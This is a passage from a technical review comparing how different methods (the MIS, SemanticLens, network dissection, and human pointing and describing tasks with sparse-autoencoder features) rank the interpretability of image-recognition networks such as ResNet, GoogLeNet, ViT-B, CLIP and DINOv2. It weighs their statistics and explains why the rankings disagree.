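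A model's average can therefore depend on what kinds of layers it has. This may put transformers at a disadvantage, because they typically use layer normalization throughout.

Depth has a less regular effect. The average score starts high in the earliest layers, dips within the first fifth of the network, and then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth. Zimmermann and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and MIS for convolutional and linear layers, but they first grouped the layers into 30 bins and averaged the scores in each, which removes most of the scatter. For individual layers, the rank correlation is 0.43, so depth matters but doesn't predict a layer's score well.

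If superposition makes units hard to understand, wider layers should score higher. They do, but binning again makes the effect look stronger than it is. For convolutional and linear layers, the rank correlation between MIS and a layer's width relative to others in the same network is 0.70 across five bins and 0.24 across individual layers. For batch normalization layers, it's only 0.10 across individual layers. In many convolutional networks, the wide layers are also the deep ones.

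Zimmermann and colleagues tentatively suggest from this result that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make models more interpretable. But in a more direct comparison from their own ranking, WideResNet-50 comes slightly below the narrower ResNet-50. Widening AlexNet gave it more concept detectors, but a network can gain detectors without its average unit becoming clearer.

Sparse autoencoders are another way to represent a layer's features with more units. Zimmermann and colleagues tried them on two layers. In a GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.912, the autoencoders' features scored about the same as the original units. In a ResNet-50 layer that averaged 0.854, an autoencoder with ten times as many units as the layer reached 0.922. Two layers are limited evidence, but the results are consistent with autoencoders helping mainly where the original units score poorly.

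### A peak after one epoch

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset, and computed the MIS after each one. The average jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, higher than the score of any finished model in the ranking. It then fell for the rest of training while accuracy rose.

Their explanation is that a network improves fastest at first by learning simple features that people find easy to understand, such as colours and basic shapes. For example, a lot of blue in a picture makes a fish somewhat more likely. Later in training, the network replaces these with more complicated features that separate the classes better but are harder to understand. The top images of the units whose scores fell most seem to support this. They share an obvious visual theme after one epoch and a less clear one after the last.

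Later layers improved the most in the first epoch, while early layers hardly improved. An earlier workshop paper by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, traced most of the rise to the last batch normalization layer in each block. The final version reports no general difference between batch normalization and convolutional layers, so it remains unclear exactly where the rise happens.

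In one way, this experiment is better evidence than the ranking that accuracy and interpretability conflict, because the architecture and the data stay the same throughout. But it covers only one training run of one network. It also doesn't contradict the finding that AlexNet begins to develop object detectors after about one pass through its data. A unit that switches from responding to "blue" to responding to "fish in murky water" has become more useful for recognising objects, even if the images that activate it most look less alike.

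### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* ranks the models in a partly different order, using measures that don't involve a forced choice. To describe a unit, the researchers take the images that activate it most (30 in their ImageNet experiments) and crop each to the part that matters for the unit. A foundation model such as CLIP or DINOv2 then turns each crop into a vector, or list of numbers.

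A unit's clarity is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of all pairs of its crops. If v₁ to vₙ are the vectors, then

clarity = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Polysemanticity is meant to show whether the crops fall into separate themes. A clustering program divides them into two groups and adds up the vectors in each group. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sums.

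Suppose a unit's 30 crops show 15 dogs and 15 cars. Two dog crops have a similarity of 0.6, as do two car crops, but a dog crop and a car crop have a similarity of only 0.1. The unit's clarity is 0.34 and its polysemanticity is 0.84. Now suppose a second unit has 30 crops with a similarity of 0.34 between every pair. The second unit's clarity is also 0.34, but its polysemanticity is only 0.11, because any two halves of the set look much the same. The MIS gives each unit a single number, which wouldn't distinguish two clear themes from one vague theme.

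The researchers also measure redundancy across a whole layer by averaging each unit's similarity to the other unit most like it. High redundancy means many units have a near-duplicate, as with the dog units that can inflate a plain count of detectors.

To check the measures, the researchers recruited more than 218 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for separate studies of clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity of two units. The correlations between the computed scores and people's judgements were above 0.74. In one task, people saw images for three units and had to pick the odd one out, and the computed measures often did better than the people. The researchers point out that workers on the platform have a reason to hurry, so this may not reflect how well people could do.

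These studies validate something narrower than the MIS does, because people agreed with the program about how alike a unit's top images are but didn't have to predict how the unit would respond to a new image. However, SemanticLens doesn't use weakly activating images, so nobody can raise a unit's score by elimination.

### Why SemanticLens gives a different order

The SemanticLens paper compared several popular ImageNet models and found that vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks were usually less interpretable. ResNets had clearer units than transformers. The narrow ResNet-18 had more polysemantic units, and the larger ResNet-101 had more redundant ones. ResNet50v2 was clearer than the standard ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but had shorter and simpler training.

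The low scores for transformers fit the MIS ranking, where both transformers from the human test are in the bottom three of the nine models. The results for convolutional networks don't fit nearly as well. The MIS ranks the small, inaccurate GoogLeNet first and falls during most of a ResNet-50's training, while SemanticLens gives higher scores to accurate networks with more training.

| | MIS | SemanticLens |
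|---|---|---|
| Layers | All except the first and last | The penultimate layer |
| Images | Whole images, strongly and weakly activating | Cropped images, strongly activating only |
| What it measures | Whether a program can match new images to the references | How alike the top images are |
| Networks compared | 835 | Several popular ones |

The choice of layer is probably the most important difference. Units in the penultimate layer feed directly into the network's choice of class, and with more training they tend to specialise in single classes. For example, the standard ResNet-50 uses one mop-like unit for both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats look like mops, while ResNet50v2 has a unit just for the dog. A unit that responds to one class has very uniform top images, so it gets high clarity. The MIS averages over the whole network, where most units are further from the final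 decision. Longer training could easily make the penultimate layer clearer and many of the other layers less clear.

The type of similarity may also matter, as the Komondor unit shows. Someone looking at its top images might quickly see that it responds to white, stringy textures. But dogs and mops are mostly unrelated in meaning, so a foundation model might place their images far apart, giving the unit a low clarity score. DreamSim was trained to measure how alike images look, so it could give such units higher scores.

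The researchers attribute the order to activation functions and width. ResNets use ReLU, so a high activation usually means that a particular pattern is present. Transformers often use smoother functions, which the researchers think makes it easier to spread features over many units. A narrow layer like ResNet-18's may have too few units for its features, which also leads to superposition. Wider layers do have higher MIS, which is consistent with the explanation about width. The researchers did not test either explanation by changing only the activation function or only the width of a network.

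A difference in cropping is also a reason for caution about the transformers. The method that crops images for convolutional networks doesn't work on transformers, so the researchers cropped by enlarging the activation map instead. If those crops contain more background, transformer units will look less clear than they are.

Computing both scores for the same penultimate units would show how much of the disagreement comes from the layers and how much from the measures. Neither group reports this comparison.

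SemanticLens includes a controlled training experiment with a penalty for high activations, which pushes each unit toward being inactive on most images. The units became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. This supports the 2023 human study's suggestion that developers will have to aim for interpretability explicitly, because larger models and datasets don't provide it on their own.

### An earlier index and a newer benchmark

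*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* had already tried to replace human judges in 2023. Its interpretability index is the average similarity between a unit's top five images, so it is closely related to clarity. The researchers mainly used LPIPS, the measure that later did worst at predicting human scores for single units.

They checked it by having a program choose the query image that most resembled any of the nine strongly activating references, ignoring the weakly activating ones. They then compared its choices with people's choices for units in a ResNet-50. Agreement was moderate in the first two of the network's four stages, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and worse in the later stages. They therefore limited most of their further analysis to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images.

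In that layer, they grouped similar activation patterns and treated the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher on the index than single units did, as one would expect under superposition. The index has not produced a ranking of models, and its weakness in later layers would make it a poor choice for one.

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) replaces the forced choice with an odd-one-out task, in which a similarity model such as DreamSim or LPIPS has to find the image that doesn't belong. If a unit's top images are consistent, an outsider should be easy to spot. A second version of the task covers a whole set of units and estimates how many distinct concepts they represent. It could measure something close to network dissection's count of unique detectors without needing a list of labels. Issa and colleagues propose the two tasks mainly for judging whether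 sparse autoencoders improve on other methods, and their conference abstract does not rank vision models.

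## Experiments in which people locate and describe features

The forced-choice experiments and the MIS both score a network's own units. If a network stores its features in superposition, a unit can score badly even though each feature it carries would be easy to understand on its own. A ranking of models by their units then partly reflects how each network spreads its features across units. Some researchers therefore test features that a second program extracts from a layer, rather than the units themselves.

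### Extracting features from a layer

Dictionary learning, the general name for this approach, describes a layer's activations as a sum of entries from a learned list, the dictionary. Each entry is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of units, such as 0.8 of unit 12 plus 0.6 of unit 40.

A sparse autoencoder is one way to learn the list. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues use a version called TopK, which works as follows for a ViT-B model:

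1. The encoder turns a patch's 768 activations, x, into 7,680 candidate values, one for each feature.
2. It keeps the 38 largest and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by its feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original 768 numbers.

In symbols, z = TopK(Ax + a) and x′ = Dz + d, where the columns of D are the directions. Training adjusts A, D, a and d to bring x′ as close to x as possible. Because only 38 features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs x best if each feature stands for something that often occurs in images. Ideally, people will recognise what that is, but training does not check whether they can.

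Some evidence suggests that learned directions are easier to understand than units. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In their user study of AlexNet, people found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important units. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues compared units only with random directions, so the two results are compatible.

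*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores each autoencoder feature by how similar its most activating images are. In a study with 1,000 questions on Mechanical Turk, the score agreed well with people's judgments of similarity. As with the clarity score in SemanticLens, the study didn't test whether people can predict a feature's response to a new picture.

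### Units against dictionary features

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) gave people the forced-choice task to compare units directly with dictionary features. They tested 80 units from each of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 and paired every unit with a feature from the same layer.

To find the feature, they took the 300 images that activate the unit most and used non-negative matrix factorization to split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. This method approximates a table of activations A by a product ZDᵀ in which no number is negative. D contains the ten directions, and Z records how much of each is present. They chose the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder, which can learn directions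 that the layer can't produce.

The first experiment closely followed the original task. In the other two, the researchers chose weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. This made it harder to choose by elimination, though they concede it only partly solved the problem. They recruited 481 people, and 392 completed the experiments successfully.

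| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary features than with units every time. In both networks, features from deeper layers were easier to understand, while depth made no significant difference for units. The features also mattered at least as much as the units to the networks' decisions, so the networks do use them.

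The dictionary features may have done better than the units partly because each feature was the most prominent of ten candidates, while the units were a random sample.

The researchers also claim that superposition affects ResNet-50 more than VGG-16. The two networks scored almost the same with units, but ResNet-50 led by 3.6 points with dictionary features. The researchers attribute this lead to ResNet-50's features being spread over more units, which makes them harder to see one unit at a time. On the MIS, which uses units, VGG-16 had scored slightly higher than ResNet-50, at 89.3% against 87.4%.

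To measure the spreading, they used a formula by Hoyer. For a direction d in a layer with p units,

H = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries (ignoring signs) and ‖d‖₂ is its length. H is 1 if the direction uses a single unit and 0 if it uses all units equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. In a layer with 256 units, these values would correspond to directions that use about 100 and 86 units equally, so the features are spread widely in both networks.

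This is weaker evidence of superposition than it may seem, because a layer with few features can also spread each of them over many units. Neither the formula nor a dictionary with only ten entries can distinguish that case from superposition.

ResNet-50's lead is also uncertain. Colin and colleagues tested it by comparing participants' averages, which accounts for chance differences between people but not between units. If scores vary as much between units as they did in the pilot for the nine-model study, 80 units per network give a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, which is larger than the lead. The experiments show fairly convincingly that the choice between units and features changes people's scores. It plausibly changes the order of models too, but two networks are too few to establish this.

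### Six models and a shared set of images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced both the units and the forced choice because they were concerned about superposition and elimination. They compared two supervised vision transformers, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, with ViT-B versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each model, they trained an autoencoder on the last layer's activations for about 1.28 million ImageNet images.

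The researchers ran all six models on 559 ImageNet photographs, one for each of 559 broader classes. For each model and photograph, they picked the three features that contributed most to the predicted class, because a random sample could include many features that have little effect on a model's output. They skipped features that were active on more than 10% of patches. Some of the models don't classify images by themselves, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each of these to get a prediction.

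This gave 1,677 trials per model but fewer distinct features, because the same feature could be important for several photographs. CLIP had 545 distinct features and ViT-B had 1,305. In a pilot, the researchers had found that testing more features made a model's score more stable than asking more people about each feature did.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates it, nine photographs that also do so, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of a photograph and records how the feature's activation changes. A region is hot if the activation tends to be high when that region is visible.

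In the pointing task, people then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, reports that 228 people did the pointing task.

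### Scoring a click

The localizability score compares a click with the RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let m be the share that are no hotter than the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. Suppose a feature responds to the lamps of a traffic light, and 70% of the pixels in the photograph are no hotter than average. A click just beside the lamps, on a pixel at the 94th percentile, scores 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.24 / 0.30), or 0.90. A click on a patch of sky at the 35th percentile scores 0.5 · (0.35 / 0.70), or 0.25.

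Random clicks would not usually average 0.5, the score Colin and colleagues call the chance level. In this example, 70% of random clicks would land below the average heat, with a mean score of 0.25, and 30% above it, with a mean of 0.75, giving an overall mean of 0.40. The more a few hot pixels raise a heatmap's average, the lower the mean score for random clicks. The scale therefore slightly disadvantages models with focal features, so correcting it would probably not help the models at the bottom.

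A more serious problem is that people tend to click on the main object rather than at random. Many of the selected features probably respond to that object, because they help to classify the photograph. The experiment has no control group that clicked without seeing the explanations, so it isn't clear how much of a score of 80% comes from understanding the feature. Clicking on the main object could also work better for some models than for others, much like elimination in the forced-choice task.

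### Scoring a description

Semanticity combines plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the feature's images. The researchers cut out the hottest area of each of the nine photographs and used CLIP to compare these crops with the text. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.26. A description written for a different feature scores 0.19 on average. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, using a language model that turns sentences into vectors.

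A feature's agreement and plausibility scores can differ. If everyone writes "dog" for a feature that responds to grass, agreement is high but plausibility is low.

### The ranking

These are the models' median scores, with the average confidence rating in the last column.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
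| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on all three measures of interpretability. Its plausibility score exceeded the 0.19 for mismatched descriptions by about a third more than SigLIP's did, although the absolute difference in plausibility was tiny. The two tasks are quite different, so a quirk of either one is less likely to have produced the result. Across the six models, the three measures correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.84.

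The claim is about models of the same size. CLIP and DINOv3 have almost the same localizability as the smaller ViT-S and are closer to it than to SigLIP or DINOv2, so the foundation models don't form a clear group at the bottom.

Clicks on the same model's features also varied widely. In a separate check, Colin and colleagues call a difference between models negligible because its effect size was 0.012. The test statistic was 123 in that check and 118 for the main localizability result, so the main result's effect size can't be much larger. A given ViT-B feature may well be harder to find than a given DINOv2 feature, even though the medians are 15 points apart.

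People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least and their clicks scored lowest. Researchers who judge a model by how clear its features seem could therefore be misled. Colin and colleagues note that others have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

### A second heatmap and a second autoencoder

The localizability score assumes that RISE correctly shows where a feature is. To test this, the researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, another method that hides parts of the image but uses a different statistic. They also trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start and recalculated the scores using only features that closely matched across the two autoencoders.

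| Model | RISE | HSIC | RISE, matched features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0% | 73.8% | 86.4% |
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 72.2% | 76.4% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 57.8% | 74.3% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 64.9% | 69.8% |

All scores were lower with HSIC, which is unsurprising because participants had learned the features from RISE heatmaps. The researchers say that the models' order stayed broadly the same. But the most important gap, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model, shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth. SigLIP and DINOv2 stayed at the bottom. The check therefore supports the low scores of those two models much better than it supports a general gap between supervised and foundation models.

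The second autoencoder causes fewer problems. Only about half of the features in CLIP and DINOv3 had a match, compared with 84% in DINOv2. But limiting the analysis to matched features changed no model's score by more than 3.3 points, and the two supervised models still had the highest scores.

The plausibility results were also largely consistent when the researchers replaced the CLIP model that scored the descriptions with six other models. ViT-B beat the four foundation models every time, and SigLIP always came last, even when a SigLIP model did the scoring.

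The autoencoders could still have affected the ranking. They reproduced about 72% of the variation in the activations of the two supervised models, 80% in DINOv2 and 90% in SigLIP. Colin and colleagues argue that these differences can't explain the ranking because the models with better reconstructions have less interpretable features. But a poor reconstruction might make a model look easier to understand. If an autoencoder captures simple patterns first and misses complicated ones, people never see the patterns in ViT-B that would have confused them. Training the autoencoders to the same reconstruction quality would test this.

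### ImageNet and the last layer

Almost every step uses ImageNet. The autoencoders were trained on its images, the linear classifiers were trained on its labels, and the features shown to participants are those that best help to tell its classes apart. This suits a model trained to classify labelled photographs. The foundation models were trained on other data and for other purposes, so some of their clearest features may be useless for classifying ImageNet, and participants would never see them.

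That limits the result to uses such as classifying everyday objects, but doesn't make it wrong, since someone who uses DINOv2 this way will rely on just these features. The order could be different for photographs of rooms or streets, with features chosen for a task such as estimating depth.

The study also covers only one layer per model. In a supervised model, the last layer feeds directly into the choice of class, so its features are likely to resemble nameable categories. CLIP's last layer instead helps match a whole picture with a caption. Testing other layers could change the ranking, since depth mattered much more in the two CLIP models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested than in most of the other models they tested.

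Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the effects of the training images or the choice of layer. The researchers also acknowledge that results from the five ViT-B models don't show whether the gap would persist at larger sizes.

### Which properties track the scores

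The researchers looked for properties that might explain why some models scored higher. The first was locality, or how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. They measured it with the Hoyer formula from the earlier study, applied to pixels instead of units. A heatmap of 100 pixels scores 0.89 if four are equally hot and the rest are cold, and 0.56 if 25 are equally hot. They averaged the score over each feature's nine photographs and then over the model's features.

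They also measured how well the similarities each model computes match people's judgments. Coarse similarity is about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine similarity is about details, such as how alike two species of butterfly look. The table gives the correlations across the six models, with the name of the dataset or benchmark in brackets.

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
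|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of heatmaps | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Attention to the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Classification (ImageNet) | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling objects apart (perceptual grouping) | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

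Only the correlations in the first two rows are statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that locality and coarse similarity correlate with interpretability, while task performance is largely unrelated to it.

The second half of that conclusion is too strong. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, and one is −0.77. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a substantial trade-off between performance and interpretability.

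The contrast between coarse similarity and accuracy also depends on the type of correlation. The researchers label the figures as Spearman correlations, which use only the models' ranks. But the figures can be reproduced from their published scores for localizability, accuracy and similarity only as Pearson correlations, and the conference abstract by Colin and colleagues labels several of them r. When calculated from ranks, the correlation of localizability with coarse similarity on THINGS is 0.77, and its correlation with ImageNet accuracy is −0.75. These correlations are about equally strong, and neither is significant.

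### Is locality really the explanation?

The evidence is strongest for locality, but its link with localizability is partly built into the method. The researchers measured both on RISE heatmaps, and participants also learned the features from RISE heatmaps. If RISE produces cleaner maps for one model than for another, that model's features will look more local and will also be easier for people to point to. Rescoring the clicks with HSIC doesn't remove the problem, because the researchers didn't remeasure locality with HSIC.

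The correlations with plausibility and agreement are more persuasive because neither measure involves clicking. But people saw the heatmaps before writing their descriptions, so even these measures aren't fully independent of RISE. A describing task without heatmaps would be a better test.

The 2023 forced-choice study found no such link. Zimmermann and colleagues expected units with a clear peak in their activation maps to be easier to understand, but the correlations between the maps' local contrast and people's scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.14, depending on the network. They also tested whether units that are inactive on most of an image, or on most images, were easier to understand, and again found no strong relationship.

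The two findings can both be right. The 2023 study compared units within a network, while the 2026 study compared the averages of six models. Models with more local features on average could be easier to understand for some other reason, even if locality made no difference to any individual feature. Colin and colleagues tested nearly 6,000 features, enough to check whether the more local features within each model also score higher, but they report only the comparison between models. The tasks also differ. Knowing a feature's location helps people point to it, but they can often pick the right one of two photographs without knowing the location.

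An activation map shows where the network represents a feature, while a RISE heatmap shows which parts of the photograph affect that feature. These places may differ in a transformer, because attention can move information from one patch to another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) found that some autoencoder features in a CLIP model are most active on patches scattered across the image, which makes it hard to tell from the activations alone what those features respond to.

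This may also explain why another study seems to favour DINOv2. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traced which patches activate which concepts and found that DINOv2 keeps the local detail needed to locate a concept correctly, while CLIP tends to confuse locations. In the pointing task, however, people did almost 9 points better with CLIP. DINOv2's patches may contain accurate information about their own part of the image, even though the features that matter most for classification draw on a wide area.

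### Retraining DINOv2 on human judgements

A correlation across six models can't show what would happen if developers changed one of these properties. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, come closer by comparing DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on NIGHTS, a collection of people's judgements about which images look alike. They gave 119 people the same pointing task and also included DINOv3.

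| Model | Match with NIGHTS judgements | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, trained on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 77.0% | 86.8% |

The extra training raised localizability by almost 16 points, to about the level of the supervised ViT-B. This comparison is better evidence than the six-model correlations because both versions of DINOv2 have the same architecture and original training.

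It also complicates two of the conclusions from the six-model study. Fine similarity, which NIGHTS measures, didn't predict interpretability there. But the six models all matched between 83.5% and 87.8% of the NIGHTS judgements, and such a narrow range could hide the effect of a much larger change. The retrained model also lost 7 points of accuracy, which looks like the kind of trade-off that the six-model study didn't find.

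Locality might connect the two studies. Colin and colleagues report that the retrained model's features looked much more local and less dependent on the rest of the scene, which could make them both easier to find and less useful for classification. They judged this by looking at examples, though, and didn't test whether people could describe the new features.

The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is another reason to be cautious about the ranking. In the six-model study, Colin and colleagues call DINOv3 an encouraging exception among the foundation models because its training explicitly promotes local features. In an earlier version of the abstract, they wrote that locality and coarse similarity "can" close the gap with supervised models, but they changed this to "might" in the current version. In the smaller study, DINOv3 scored 7 points higher than DINOv2, but the difference wasn't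 significant once the analysis accounted for variation between participants and between photographs. ViT-B's lead over CLIP and DINOv3 in the six-model study is slightly under 7 points, and the tests reported for it don't account for this variation.

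## Why the rankings differ

Only three network families appear in both the network dissection ranking and the human experiment with nine models, and two of them appear in different sizes. Zhou and colleagues dissected ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201.

| Family | Unique detectors | Human score | MIS | MIS, less extreme images |
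|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 3rd | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| ResNet | 1st | below GoogLeNet | 2nd | 3rd |
| DenseNet | 2nd | below GoogLeNet | 3rd | 2nd |

The human scores of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 appear only as points in a plot, and most differences between the nine models weren't significant, so the order of these two is uncertain.

The rankings therefore disagree about GoogLeNet, which comes last of the three by unique detectors and first on every other measure. This is not very surprising, because even if the two kinds of ranking were unrelated, GoogLeNet would come first in the second kind a third of the time.

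The automated ranking adds a fourth family. VGG-16 has an average MIS of 0.893 and ResNet-50 has 0.874, so the order by MIS is GoogLeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-201. By unique detectors it is ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet. Of the six pairs, only ResNet and DenseNet are in the same order in both rankings. Two random orders of four networks would disagree at least this much one time in six, so the reversal may be real, but four families are too few to establish it.

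A better comparison should be possible with existing data. The 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues scored include ResNet-152, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, architectures that Zhou and colleagues also dissected. The paper by Zimmermann and colleagues doesn't print the averages for these three models.

DenseNet's position is the least certain. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the shortcomings of the MIS with eight units for which it was clearly too high or too low, and five of them come from DenseNet-201. This suggests that the MIS may be less reliable for this network, although eight selected examples are weak evidence.

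### Agreements and clashes

The two lines of work also give general findings that apply beyond these few networks.

| Question | Network dissection | Human tests and MIS |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on labels help? | Yes, against self-supervised AlexNets | Yes, against foundation models of the same size |
| Do wider layers help? | Yes, they match more concepts | Yes, their units have a higher MIS |
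| How does accuracy relate to the score? | Positively | Negatively, for the MIS |
| What happens during training? | Object detectors appear early | The MIS peaks after one epoch, then falls |

Both tests favor networks trained to sort photographs into named categories, which may partly explain why the tests agree about labels. Broden consists of named categories, and Colin and colleagues chose the features that help most to tell ImageNet's classes apart.

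The MIS doesn't use names, and its results for CLIP models are mixed. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 ranks just above the ordinary one, while the CLIP version of ViT-B/32 ranks below the ordinary one and last overall. Both comparisons hold in the harder version of the test, but ConvNeXt-B ranks last there.

Both findings favor wider layers, but on different measures. Bau and colleagues found more concepts in a wider AlexNet layer, while the MIS result is about how clear the units are. Among convolutional and linear layers, the wider ones tended to have higher scores for their worst, middle and best units, so the higher average isn't due to a few good units. Comparing WideResNet-50 with ResNet-50 is more direct but gives no clear answer, since WideResNet-50 ranks lower in the ordinary version of the test and higher in the harder one.

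The findings conflict over how interpretability relates to accuracy partly because the researchers measured different kinds of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared a network's object detectors with how well its activations worked for new tasks, whereas the MIS falls as accuracy rises on ImageNet, the task the networks were trained or fine-tuned for. One dissection result looks more like the MIS pattern, since batch normalization made AlexNet slightly more accurate but left it with many fewer detectors.

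The results on training are easier to reconcile. Early in training, when the MIS peaks, many units may respond to simple things such as colours, and Broden has only 11 colours. If every unit in a layer detected a colour perfectly, the layer could have an MIS close to 1 but at most 11 unique detectors. As units switched from colours to various objects, the number of unique detectors would rise and the MIS could easily fall.

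Zimmermann and colleagues think that complex features replace simple ones during training, but Zhou and colleagues found no such general shift in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At least one unit did change this way during fine-tuning. It had detected white dogs, then was labeled "white" and "crystalline" before it became a waterfall detector.

### Counting concepts or averaging units

Two rankings can disagree even if they are based on the same judgement of every unit. As an invented example, suppose that people score 95% on any unit that is a concept detector and 75% on any other unit.

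| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 256 | 2,048 |
| Concept detectors | 64 | 400 |
| Different concepts | 50 | 150 |
| Share of units that are detectors | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| Average human score | 80.0% | 78.9% |

Layer B ranks higher by count, with 150 concepts to layer A's 50, because it has eight times as many units. Layer A ranks higher by average, at 80.0% to 78.9%, because a larger share of its units are detectors. The rankings differ even though every unit was assessed correctly.

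In this example, the average is 75% plus 20 points times the share of detectors. B's average would exceed A's if B had more than 512 detectors, even if the extra ones all detected dogs and the number of concepts stayed at 150. If people could only guess on B's other 1,648 units, B's average would drop to 58.8%, but B would still rank first by number of concepts.

In the MIS results, the best units of most models score about equally well, and the models differ mainly in their worst units. A count of detectors leaves out units that match no concept, so it would probably miss most of that difference.

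Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units brings the dissection ranking only partly into line with the MIS ranking, so counting explains only part of the difference. VGG has the most unique detectors per unit, which moves it ahead of ResNet, as in the MIS ranking. But it also puts VGG ahead of GoogLeNet, which has the highest MIS.

However, the right comparison would use the share of all units that pass the cut-off, including duplicates. Counting only unique detectors per unit penalises duplicates, which make no difference to the average human score. Zhou and colleagues report that three training runs of AlexNet had similar total numbers of detectors, so they had evidently calculated totals for some networks, but they rank the architectures only by unique detectors. This explanation has the best support of all, and the missing figures should take little work to produce.

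### One layer or many

The dissection ranking uses each network's last convolutional layer, where most object detectors are. The human experiment and the MIS cover nearly the whole network. ResNet could therefore have an excellent last layer and many mediocre ones before it. If so, GoogLeNet's lead should disappear once the comparison uses only last layers.

The SemanticLens results for penultimate layers favour the more accurate convolutional networks, which is consistent with that explanation, but SemanticLens also measures clarity differently from the MIS.

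Other evidence points against this explanation. In the human experiment, a layer's position had little relation to its score in most networks. In the MIS data, scores rise through most of the network but drop in the last tenth, so the last layers don't score highest.

The human and MIS averages also weight layers differently. Zimmermann and colleagues first drew a layer and then a unit within it, so a narrow early layer counts as much as a wide late one. The MIS average covers every unit, so late layers count for more because they usually have more units. If weak early layers explained ResNet's lower ranking, we would expect ResNet to gain on GoogLeNet under the MIS average. GoogLeNet comes first under both averages, but this is only indirect evidence against that explanation because the human scores are too noisy to show a small gain.

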